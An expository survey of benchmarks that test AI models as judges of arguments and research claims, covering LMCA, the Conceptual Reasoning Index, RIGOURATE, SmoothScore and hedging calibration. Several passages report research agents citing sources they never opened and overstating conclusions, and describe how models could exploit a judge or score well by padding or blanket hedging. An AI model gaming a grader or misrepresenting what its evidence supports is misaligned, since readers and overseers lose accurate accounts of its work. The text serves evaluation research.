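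| Rating | Emery Cooper | Caspar Oesterheld | Chi Nguyen | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Correctness | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Opus 4 correctly identified the first premise as describing a belief, but still concluded that it "smuggles in normative content". Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict after little reasoning.

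Their "custom weighted loss" turns such differences into one number. If Δ is the distance between the model's rating and the expert's, then

loss = 0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(strength × centrality) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue)

Against Emery Cooper's ratings, Opus 4's loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. Most of this loss comes from one mistake, which counts twice because raters start from strength × centrality when they choose the overall rating. By the same formula, Oesterheld's loss against Cooper's ratings is 0.02 and Nguyen's is 0.045.

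When the expert rates clarity below 0.5, the formula uses only clarity and the overall rating, weighted equally, because the other ratings mean little if the expert couldn't tell what the critic was arguing.

### Ranking critiques of the same position

A loss based on distances partly rewards a judge for giving ratings close to the average. The average overall rating in the 2025 dataset was a little over 0.3, so a judge could avoid many large errors by rating every critique 0.3 without assessing any of them. When Cooper and colleagues tried squared error on the overall ratings, only a few frontier models beat a judge that always gave the average.

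Their other measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, compares two critiques of the same position. The loss is 0 if the model ranks them in the same order as the expert. If the model reverses the order, the loss is the difference between the expert's two overall ratings, and if the model ties them, the loss is half that difference. The researchers average the losses over all the pairs for each position, then over all positions.

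Reversing two critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 adds only 0.02 to the ranking error, while reversing the two Aunt Dahlia critiques would add 1 under Emery Cooper's ratings. But a judge that gave the better critique 0.95 and the weaker one 0.90 would have no ranking error, even though it rated both as excellent. The ranking error therefore suits someone choosing between critiques, but someone who wants to know whether a particular critique is good also needs the other loss.

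On 856 pairs, GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error of the 2025 models, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings get about half the pairs wrong, so reversing every pair would give an error of about 0.35. GPT-5's error was a little under a quarter of that maximum. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112.

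### How closely the experts agreed

To validate the ratings, four experts rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions. A fifth rated 43 of them and a sixth rated 23. They first rated the critiques without seeing one another's ratings, then discussed their differences for 7 to 8 hours over two meetings, and further in writing. Their instructions were to change a rating only because of the arguments, not just because others disagreed.

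Cooper and colleagues used the custom loss to measure how far each expert's ratings were from the group's final average. Losses ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 for the experts' initial ratings and from 0.058 to 0.069 for their final ones. GPT-5's loss was 0.169. The comparison favours the experts because the average includes their own ratings but not GPT-5's.

Emery Cooper also rechecked most of her ratings before the discussion, which reduced her loss by over a third, from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best model judges' ratings while rechecking, but these seemed to help much less than the rereading itself.

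The large initial disagreements most often came from different readings of the position or critique, or from different views of how much detail a refutation needs. Some were about whether a line of argument was right. Large differences in correctness ratings often came from bad guesses at the proportion of true statements and were easy to resolve.

Discussion brought most of the large disagreements down to 0.3 or less between any two raters, but three stayed large:

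- In one, the raters had read the text differently, and each continued to find the other's reading implausible.
- Another concerned a position that only active interference by others can make a person unfree, so poverty can't. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removes their legs at birth. It argues that both are equally unable to walk, so it is odd to call only the second one unfree. Raters differed on how compelling this comparison is, and their overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78.
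- The last position was that the state should mix ethnic groups in every district, relocating households if necessary. The critique replies that people have a right to choose where they live. Anyone who proposes relocation has presumably thought of that already, so raters had to decide how far the objection was "priced in". Their overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

In the last two cases, all the raters understood the critique and agreed that it attacked something central. They differed on how much it should change a reader's mind, which is hard to settle by pointing to a line in the text.

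Larger samples gave similar results. On the 209 critiques that both Oesterheld and Emery Cooper had rated, Oesterheld's loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, while GPT-5's was 0.208. Alexander Kastner's loss was 0.159 on 127 critiques, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5, and Nguyen's was 0.151 on 103 critiques, compared with 0.211 for GPT-5. In 2025, the best model agreed with Cooper, the main rater, less than her colleagues did, though the difference was fairly small.

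### The 2026 release and its leaderboard

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset with a different score. The old and new figures are easy to confuse, especially since the 2025 version had 1,458 *ratings* and the 2026 version has 1,461 *critiques*.

| | September 2025 paper | August 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
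| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Score | Custom loss and ranking error, where lower is better | Correlation with the experts × 100, where higher is better |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, defines the new score as the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. An ideal judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy. Rating every critique 0.2 too high would not lower a judge's score. Unlike the ranking error, the correlation also measures whether a judge can tell a weak critique of one position from a strong critique of another.

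LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and ACCoRD and DTBench make up 20% each. ACCoRD tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't consider "A and B" more probable than A alone. DTBench is a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. The index's estimated ceiling is 91, which is the result of scoring 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

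As of August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the index with a score of 73.6 (±2.1). The other two benchmarks can contribute at most 40 points, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA. Claude Fable 5 scored lower on the index, although it answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly and did better than Opus 5 on many other benchmarks.

Cooper and colleagues found that index scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. They loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027. After that, a higher score might mean only that a model is better at predicting the noise in these experts' ratings.

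They have also used LMCA to rate new critiques. One model writes a critique of a position that already has several rated critiques, and another rates it using the rubric, with the earlier ratings as examples. They report that these ratings are fairly accurate, but the index doesn't yet include them.

### Training a judge on the experts' ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to improve a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, with LMCA ratings. The model reads a position and a critique and answers with one digit from 0 to 9, without writing out its reasoning. The researchers then average the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If the model puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 3, the result is 6.

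The model was trained to spread its probability in a bell curve around the expert's rating, so that a near miss is penalized only slightly. If training had only matched the average of its distribution to the expert's rating, the model could have put half its probability on the lowest digit and half on the highest whenever the right rating was in the middle.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways. Each time, the trained model had a lower ranking error than the original, and it closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques.

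One test set included critiques that experts had rated 0.1 or lower. The original model gave 0.9 or higher to 29% of those written by models, but to only 10% of those written by people. After training, it rated none of them that high. A judge could achieve this by lowering all its ratings, but that wouldn't have improved its ranking error.

The original model may have given credit for fluent or confident writing rather than good argument. But the way the dataset was built could also explain some of the difference. Its creators used model judges to choose which model-written critiques to include, and looked partly for ones that the judges overrated. The sample is also small. The percentages represent about 17 of the 58 poor critiques by models and about 4 of the 42 by people.

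To test whether the trained model had only learned to recognize a style, the researchers had the critiques rewritten in different words. The improvement persisted, so the model was probably not relying on the original wording. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, and the model did worse than before training on two of the five test sets. Longer training seemed to help. On one test set, the error on Mandarin critiques was 0.098 before training, 0.084 after the standard training and 0.055 after four times as many passes through the data.

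Rewriting doesn't remove every shortcut a judge could take. For example, a vague critique probably stays vague in any wording, so a judge could learn to mark down vagueness without following the argument. The researchers want to use judges like this one to train other models, and they expect those models to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Superficial cues in research reports

AI-written research reports also reach conclusions that nobody can prove, and they give a judge much more text to be distracted by. Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, had people and models compare pairs of such reports. They define logical quality by how well a reader can trace, understand and verify the reasoning, and divide it into eight dimensions:

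| What the reader must be able to do | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Trace the argument | A clear answer to the question; sections that support it; no contradictions |
| Understand the steps | Concepts introduced before use; each passage building on the one before |
| Verify the conclusion | Relevant and sufficient evidence; explicit links from evidence to conclusion; suitable qualifications and counterarguments |

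Some faults in these reports are as definite as an error in a proof. One report divided China's households into nine strata, and the shares it gave for strata 2 to 9 add up to about 106%. Other faults are gaps in the reasoning, as in a market report that claimed growth in the biomedical industry had increased demand for devices that break open cells. It didn't explain which laboratory work had expanded or why that work needed more of these devices. The claim is plausible, and an informed author could probably supply the explanation.

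Zhao and colleagues then altered a sample of 300 reports to see what would mislead model judges. Among the surface changes, padding a report with repetition most reliably made judges prefer it. Adding headings and signposts also swayed some judges, as did labelling existing statements as "evidence". Adding cautious phrases had the weakest effect.

Other changes damaged the reasoning, for instance by deleting the link between a cause and its supposed effect. OpenAI's o3 was relatively likely to miss deleted links and breaks between neighbouring passages. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason tend to fill in missing links themselves, as some proof graders do.

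They also trained their own judge, LogicJudge, which agreed with human preferences on 73% to 75% of pairs in three test sets. That was the highest agreement on each set, but padding still influences its judgments, and on the smallest set, with 102 pairs, it beat Qwen3-Max by only one pair.

### Whose standard it is

Emery Cooper rated all but five of the 951 critiques in the 2025 dataset and all but 16 of the 1,461 in the 2026 release. The other raters in 2025 were three of her co-authors and two colleagues. A sceptic could object that LMCA measures agreement with one person, and that the validation shows only that like-minded people give similar ratings.

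Some evidence counts against this objection. In the validation, raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion, so at least in that case they can't simply have been rewarding conclusions they liked. Models that do better on other tests also tend to agree more with Cooper, although the basic prompt doesn't tell them who the raters are. If her ratings mostly reflected personal taste, general ability would help less in predicting them.

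However, models could have learned to predict the ratings partly without judging the quality of the critiques. In the 2025 dataset, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong, so a judge can predict the ratings somewhat better just by recognizing who wrote a critique. Cooper also reviewed the ratings on which she differed most from the best model judges, which may have moved some of her ratings closer to theirs.

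The rubric includes choices that other philosophers might reject. It gives no weight to appeals to authority, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" has a strength of 0 as an objection to dualism. When a position is ambiguous, raters give the most weight to the plausible reading under which the critique does worst. Someone who counted expert opinion as evidence, or gave critics the benefit of the doubt, would often give different ratings without reasoning any worse.

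Raters' background knowledge also affects their ratings. One position in the dataset is that choosing a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find this view attractive at first, but philosophers have raised serious problems for it. The raters tried to weigh its initial appeal against these problems and didn't always agree. A group with different philosophical training might weigh them differently.

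Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. A good test would be to have philosophers from outside their circle, who reject its members' views on ethics or decision theory, independently rate a sample with the same rubric. If their losses against Cooper's ratings were close to her colleagues' 0.14 to 0.16, the objection would be much weaker. If the losses were much larger and the disagreements followed the philosophers' own views, a high LMCA score would partly reflect that a model shares the group's outlook.

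Adding raters wouldn't be enough if they all used the same rubric. ReportLogic had 25 annotators, three for each pair of reports. Their kappa was 0.37 without a rubric, 0.67 with fixed definitions of the eight dimensions, and 0.71 with a rubric that a model tailored to each pair. Raw agreement rose less steeply, from 70% to 79% and then 82%. Most of the improvement came with the fixed definitions, so whoever wrote them strongly influenced what all 25 annotators counted as good reasoning.

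## Measuring whether a conclusion claims too much or too little

LMCA's experts rate how much support an argument gives, but they don't separately record whether its conclusion matches that support. A conclusion can claim more or less than the argument supports, so a scorer needs a measure that shows both the direction and the size of the mismatch.

### From a claim to a signed difference

The measurement has four steps:

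1. Extract the claim along with its qualifications.
2. Find the support offered for it, including anything that counts against it.
3. State the strongest conclusion that this support permits.
4. Subtract the strength of that conclusion from the strength of the claim.

A positive difference is an overstatement, a negative one is an understatement, and zero means the claim is calibrated.

*Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) compares the strength of causal claims in press releases with the strength of those in the abstracts of the papers they describe. Experts in two earlier studies had rated the claims. On Wright and Augenstein's version of the scale, 0 is a statement of no relationship, 1 is a correlation, 2 is a conditional claim such as "might cause", and 3 is a direct statement of causation. If an abstract reports that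 coffee drinkers have fewer strokes (1) and the press release says that coffee prevents strokes (3), the difference is +2.

Wright and Augenstein kept only the direction of the difference in strength between a press release's claim and the abstract's, not its size. Of 663 press releases, 144 exaggerated the abstract's claim, 113 downplayed it, and 406 matched it. People presumably wrote nearly all of these texts, so the figures don't measure how language models behave. They do show that a study that checks for both errors can find understatement almost as often as overstatement.

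Their comparison treats the abstract as the support, which skips the second and third steps. Those steps are harder to do well, but the first can also go wrong. If a report's conclusion is that a method works on short texts but fails on long ones, an extractor could keep only the first half and make a calibrated claim look overstated. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) instruct their extractor to skip any conclusion it can't state coherently with its qualifications. Li adds that a title, a figure or a press release can imply more than any sentence in the text states. A rater therefore has to decide whether to score the literal claim or the implied one.

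The third step may not yield a single strongest conclusion. After a small but careful trial in men over 60, an author could write that a drug lowered blood pressure in these patients, or that it probably lowers blood pressure in older men generally. Neither claim is simply stronger, because the first is more certain and the second is broader. Li's framework allows for a set of such claims, and an author who makes any of them counts as calibrated.

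### Scope, certainty, causation and novelty

Overstatements differ in what they exaggerate. The causal example below is the invented one about coffee, and the others come from work on research claims.

| Kind | What the evidence supports | Overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Some image models built on self-attention perform well with less training compute in particular comparisons | Self-attention models need substantially fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting |
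| Certainty | In experiments, a model's embeddings (the numbers that represent its inputs) tend to move towards the origin | "We formally prove" that they converge there |
| Causation | Coffee drinkers have fewer strokes | Coffee prevents strokes |
| Novelty | A robotic laboratory made a set of target compounds under specified criteria | The laboratory discovered 43 new materials |

The example about scope is from Singha Roy and colleagues, and the one about certainty is from James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*. The last example concerns A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory that Li discusses. Making a compound is experimental evidence, but it doesn't establish that the compound is new. That requires identifying its crystal phase correctly and checking it against databases of known materials.

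The four kinds need different corrections. For example, "coffee may prevent strokes in everyone" is suitably tentative but too broad for a study of middle-aged nurses.

A scorer should also record a separate difference for each kind, such as certainty or scope, because errors in opposite directions can cancel when added. Suppose an author writes, based on a conclusive trial in older men, that the drug "might help patients of every age". This claim is one level too weak in certainty and one level too broad in scope, so the differences add up to zero even though both are errors.

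### A ladder of claims

Li proposes a single scale for scientific claims, with seven levels:

| Level | What the claim asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An AI system proposed a possible mechanism or candidate | Consistency with the literature |
| 1 | A model or simulation supports it | Computational tests with baselines |
| 2 | An experiment supports it in the system studied | Controls and statistics |
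| 3 | Independent data or experiments support it | Replication by another group or on another dataset |
| 4 | The causal mechanism is stable under intervention | Perturbation experiments and negative controls |
| 5 | The regularity holds across conditions, within stated limits | Replication in several contexts |
| 6 | The finding can support a drug, material or engineering use | Evidence of safety, efficacy and performance in use |

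Li calls the difference between the level a claim needs and the level its evidence reaches the claim-evidence gap. In the earlier example about leukemia drugs, tests on cell lines would put the evidence at about level 2, while "discovered new treatments" is a level 6 claim. The gap is +4, which is a large overstatement, but it shouldn't be averaged with other gaps as if every step on the ladder were equally big.

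The order of the levels is also debatable. A single well-run randomized trial can establish causation before anyone replicates it, so one rater might place it at level 2 and another at level 4. Li accepts that the ladder is a template each field has to adapt, and notes that a formally checked proof can justify a theorem without replication.

Li writes that much current evidence from AI research systems lies around levels 1 to 3 and that public descriptions can drift towards levels 4 to 6. This is an informed judgment rather than a count. The ladder is a proposal, which Li illustrates with worked examples and a simulation on synthetic data.

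### Checking a paper's claims against its own results

RIGOURATE scores overstatement in machine learning papers. It takes claims from the abstract and introduction and looks for support for them in the rest of the paper. James and colleagues built it from more than 10,000 claims in 872 papers submitted to the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. They used only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score. This reduces noise but excludes papers that reviewers disagreed about, whose claims may be the hardest to judge.

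To find the evidence, software splits the body of each paper into numbered sentences, and several language models vote on which ones support a given claim. Models that can read images do the same for tables and figures. The researchers checked a sample of 100 majority choices and found that over 91% were correct. They then trained smaller models to rank passages by relevance. The best of these improved from 45.9 to 54.2 on a scale where 100 means that every supporting passage ranks above the rest.

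The search prompt covers only evidence that *supports* the claim. If a paper claims a general improvement but reports two failures in a later section, those failures may never reach the scorer.

The overstatement labels also come from language models. Eight models gave each claim a score from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), first from the paper alone and then with each of its peer reviews. The reviews brought some expert criticism into the labels but raised the scores by only 0.028 on average.

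James and colleagues trained a model on the roughly 160,000 individual scores so that it would learn from the disagreements as well as the typical verdict. They tested it against the average score for each claim using the concordance correlation coefficient, which resembles an ordinary correlation but also falls if a model's scores are consistently too high or too low.

| Model | Concordance with the average label |
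|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 0.323 |
| The best models without training | 0.493 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text | 0.529 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text and images | 0.578 |

Training clearly helped the model predict the panel's scores. Two evaluators with PhD-level expertise also each rated 30 claims from 1 to 5, and the panel's automatic scores agreed with their ratings at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62. This is encouraging, but 30 claims is a small sample, and the comparison tested the panel's labels rather than the trained model. If the panel misses some kind of overstatement, the trained model will probably learn to miss it too.

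### Research reports that smooth over their sources

A research agent is a language model that searches for documents and writes a report with citations. Its conclusions often combine many sources, and a claim can have a supporting citation even though the same source, or another that the report cites, limits the claim. Singha Roy and colleagues call it *smoothing* when a report turns mixed or conditional evidence into a more decisive conclusion than the evidence allows.

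Their measure, SmoothScore, works in five stages:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight.
2. For each conclusion, one model searches the cited documents for support, and another searches them for evidence that a sceptic would raise.
3. A model identifies the topics on which the documents bear on the claim, such as cost or accuracy.
4. It sorts the evidence from both searches by topic.
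5. A judge, GPT-5, scores the claim from 1 to 5.

The sceptical search finds evidence that RIGOURATE's search misses. Sorting the quotations by topic then keeps the judge from just counting those for and against, since ten passages about speed don't offset one about accuracy.

The judge scores a claim by the smallest change that would make it faithful to the evidence. A claim scores 1 if it needs no change, 2 if it needs an added caveat, and 3 if some material part has to change, such as "always" to "in small models". It scores 4 if the conclusion has to become much narrower or explicitly mixed, and 5 if it needs replacing. What counts against a claim depends on its wording, so one failure refutes "X always works" but not "X can work".

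The researchers tested seven systems on four sets of questions. These are the results on the largest set, ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions about frontier AI research:

| System | Mean score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% |
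| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% |

The first three and Claude Sonnet 5 are general models with web search, and the others are specialized research systems. Gemini Deep Research cited about 39 documents per report, compared with about 9 for Luna, so it had more to condense. But QUEST cited only about 10 and overstated more than half its claims. Among reports by the same system, the number of documents cited was almost unrelated to the score.

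One recurring fault, which lies as much in the argument as in the conclusion, is to infer how techniques will work together from evidence about each one separately. A report claimed that three techniques, used together, would let a very large model keep growing without becoming much slower. Each technique can save computation in some settings, but each also adds overhead, and the evidence didn't include a test of all three together. The premises about the separate techniques could therefore all be true while the conclusion is false.

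The reliability of the percentages depends on the judge, GPT-5. Two of the researchers scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score to 58% of the claims and came within one point of each other on 96%. GPT-5 agreed with one of them about as often, at 56% and 93%. However, of the claims GPT-5 scored 3 or higher, that researcher scored only 62% at 3 or higher. Unless GPT-5 gave lower scores to a similar number of claims that the researcher scored 3 or higher, the table overstates how often a person would object.

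Other judges gave still higher scores. For the Gemini Deep Research claims in this sample, the researcher's mean was 2.71, GPT-5's 3.04, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.83 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 4.42. All of them ranked the three systems in the same order, so the ranking is better established than the rates.

### Citing documents without reading them

The agents often cited documents they had not opened. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 95 of 496 cited documents (19%), and Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which leaves little room for a study's limitations.

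Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether this causes smoothing by having both models write their reports again, with or without the full text of the documents and with or without instructions to match claims to the evidence. The table shows the share of claims that scored 3 or more.

| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, as before | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
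| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Both models overstated claims partly because they hadn't read the documents, since supplying the documents helped. But Sonnet 5 still overstated half its claims when given the full text. The largest improvement came when the model had both the evidence and a reason to use it.

Instructions like these could also make a model hedge everything, which would improve its SmoothScore. In the researchers' example, at least, the change was substantive. The original report said a system that keeps learning should protect its old knowledge softly and never freeze it permanently, despite evidence that freezing works. The new version listed freezing among the options.

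Agents that read only abstracts may pick up overstatement from the papers. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate from 1 to 10 how strongly articles stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusions. The ratings covered about 14,000 articles in eight journals from one publisher, MDPI. The claim was weakest in the discussion in six of the journals, and about equally strong in all three sections in the humanities and social sciences journals.

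Thelwall deliberately had no person check these ratings, because the study was about how a language model would interpret the text, so the results may not match what readers perceive. The ratings also don't show which section is right, since a discussion can be too cautious. Still, a scorer who checks a claim against the abstract, as Wright and Augenstein did, may be comparing one overstatement with another.

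### Conclusions that claim too little

An agent could improve its SmoothScore by rewriting every "X works" as "X can work in some cases". Few findings would count against the weaker claim, so the judge would have little reason to ask for a change. This would be true even if the evidence showed that X nearly always works, because the scale has no score for a conclusion that should be stronger.

RIGOURATE scores overstatement from 0 upwards, so it also can't penalise a claim for saying too little. James and colleagues wrote several versions of one claim about embeddings, all with the same evidence. The version with "We formally prove" scored 0.85, and a plain statement that the embeddings move towards the origin during training scored 0.2. A weaker version, in which "observations suggest" that this movement is "one of several dynamics", got the lowest score, 0.1, though it may claim too little.

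Li's gap can be negative, but the quantity that Li calls epistemic debt turns every negative gap into zero:

debt = max(0, claim-evidence gap)

Suppose a system overstates five conclusions by one level and understates five others by one level. Its average debt is 0.5, the same as if the second five had been stated at the right level. The average signed gap is 0, which is more misleading because a system that made no mistakes would get the same score. A report should give the two rates separately, here 50% overstated and 50% understated.

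These measures leave out understatement because their designers wanted to catch exaggeration. But an unnecessary hedge also causes problems for someone deciding whether to rely on an argument. A reader may ignore a proved result, or spend a week checking a case that the proof already covers.

### Hedging and confidence

Research on hedging by language models mostly compares a model's wording with its confidence rather than with its argument. The usual measure of wording is decisiveness, which *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines as the probability a reader would give to a statement based only on its wording. "It is" could score close to 1 and "it might be" close to 0.5. Researchers often estimate confidence by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often its answers conflict.

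Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the two at each step of a model's reasoning. Their score for a step is

1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

The absolute value hides the direction of the error. With a confidence of 0.6, a step scores 0.7 whether its decisiveness is 0.9 or 0.3. Their averages make it possible to recover the sign, however. They compared two small models with versions that other researchers had trained on long chains of reasoning:

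| Model | Questions | Decisiveness minus confidence, original | After reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Competition mathematics | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Graduate-level questions | −0.04 | −0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Competition mathematics | +0.03 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Graduate-level questions | +0.05 | −0.34 |

The confidence figures come from the models' internal states and token probabilities. They stayed high after training, while the language became much more hesitant, with more self-questioning and correction. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without tying that caution to real uncertainty. The shift is better evidence than the exact values, because decisiveness and confidence are measured in different ways. A second confidence measure showed a shift in the same direction.

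This is a clear case of a model hedging more than its confidence warrants, but the hedging occurred in the reasoning and not necessarily in the final answer. A model can reasonably write "Wait, let me check that" halfway through a calculation and still state its answer without hedging.

A model's confidence is also a poor measure of how well its conclusions are supported. On a very hard set of expert questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had an average confidence of 0.82 and a decisiveness of 0.55, so it hedged too much by this standard. But it answered only 11% of the questions correctly, so it should have hedged far more given its accuracy.

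*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) instead compares whether an answer was hedged with whether it was correct. Models hedged 11.1% of their right answers and 24.7% of their wrong ones, so they made both errors, but they failed to hedge wrong answers much more often than they hedged right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time, so hedging was only a weak sign that an answer was wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, a reader who judged by their wording would pick out the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

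*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier studies with similar results. In work from 2025, models hedged little because they favoured sounding helpful and decisive. In a 2023 study, they reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. Whether a model hedges too much or too little seems to depend on its training and the task, so a scorer shouldn't assume that all errors are in the same direction.

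None of these studies directly measures whether an argument's conclusion claims too little. To find that out, someone still has to read the argument and work out the strongest conclusion it permits.

### Disagreement about how strong a claim is

Two raters can give the same claim different signed scores because they disagree about how strongly the evidence supports it or because they interpret its wording differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that people vary substantially in how much uncertainty they read into the same hedge. If one rater takes "probably" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 85%, the first could score a sentence as an understatement and the second could score it as an overstatement, even though they agree about the evidence.

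One response is to represent the confidence a phrase conveys as a probability distribution instead of a single number. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), this distribution can be narrow for "certainly" and wide for "possibly". Another response is to give raters a standard wording for each strength of claim. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) uses "X is associated with Y" for a correlation and "X might cause Y under circumstance Z" for a conditional causal claim. Raters can usually match a sentence to one of these wordings more easily than they can agree on a percentage.

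It also helps if raters score the strength of the claim and the strength of the support separately before subtracting one from the other. If only their claim scores differ, they need a better guide to interpreting words such as "probably". Such a guide won't resolve a difference in their support scores, which is a disagreement about the argument itself.

A scorer also can't derive one number for "likely" from a model's own usage and apply it to every report. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* calculates the average internal confidence behind each hedge a model uses. Across 13 models and 11 datasets, different hedges had similar averages, and the average for the same hedge changed from task to task. Much of the apparent stability in the hedges' ranking came from counting "no hedge" as one of them. Without it, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's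 rankings on different tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

### When caution looks like accuracy

Some rubrics count or reward hedges without considering whether the evidence calls for them. A prompt in *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, rates hedging from 1 to 5 by how many caveats and opposing views a response includes. One in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) gives up to four points for phrases such as "I think" and "it depends", because they make a speaker sound more open to other views. Both rubrics suit their purposes, but neither would work as a measure of calibration. They would rate "n³−n is often divisible by 6" as more careful than "n³−n is always divisible by 6", even though the second statement is proven for every integer n.

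A grader with a better rubric could still score claims by looking only for strong words. In RIGOURATE, claims with higher overstatement scores contain more words like "guaranteed", "fully" and "exactly". Overstated claims are likely to contain such words, but a grader that only looked for strong words would produce the same pattern. The versions of the claim about embeddings can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers changed the wording and kept the evidence fixed.

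The opposite test, which keeps the claim fixed and changes its support, would be more revealing. For example, the sentence "the method always terminates" could be paired first with a complete proof, then with ten successful runs. A grader that compares the claim with its support should accept the first pair and mark the second as overstated. If it gives both the same score, it is rating the sentence's tone and ignoring the support.

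A second test keeps the argument fixed and varies the conclusion in both directions. With a valid proof, the exact theorem should score zero, a broader theorem above zero, and a hedged version below zero. A grader that favors the hedged version is rewarding caution instead of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, because cautious phrases had the weakest effect of the surface changes they made to research reports. But their judges were rating logical quality, and cautious phrases may have more effect on a judge told to look for overstatement.

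Useful qualifications also tend to be specific. *Wrong with Confidence* includes questions that leave out who or what they refer to, so any direct answer rests on an assumption. Models stated the assumption or noted the missing context in only 27 of 471 answers. Readers can learn when an answer applies from "Assuming you mean the 2024 election", but not from "I believe", which only makes the answer sound more modest. A scorer can check a qualification by asking which case it excludes and whether the argument leaves that case open.

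## Reporting what is solved, partly solved and still open

A claim that an AI system "solved" an open problem can mean that it proved the whole conjecture, one case of it, or something already published in a journal. A status report states both the original problem and the result proved, so that readers can compare the two.

### What a status report contains

Suppose the problem is to find every integer n for which 12 divides n³−n, and a model proves that 12 divides it for every odd n. When n is odd, n−1 and n+1 are both even, so 4 divides (n−1)n(n+1). The earlier proof showed that 3 always divides this product, so by the rule about common factors 12 does too. A status report on this proof could look like this:

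| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem | For which integers n does 12 divide n³−n? |
| Statement proved | 12 divides n³−n for every odd n |
| Assumptions | None beyond ordinary arithmetic |
| Cases covered | Odd n |
| Still open | Which even n work (n = 2 does not, because 2³−2 = 6) |
| Earlier results | 6 divides n³−n for every n |
| How checked | One mathematician read the proof; there is no Lean version |

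The report also needs a date, since someone may solve the problem for even n the next day. The full answer is every n except those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4.

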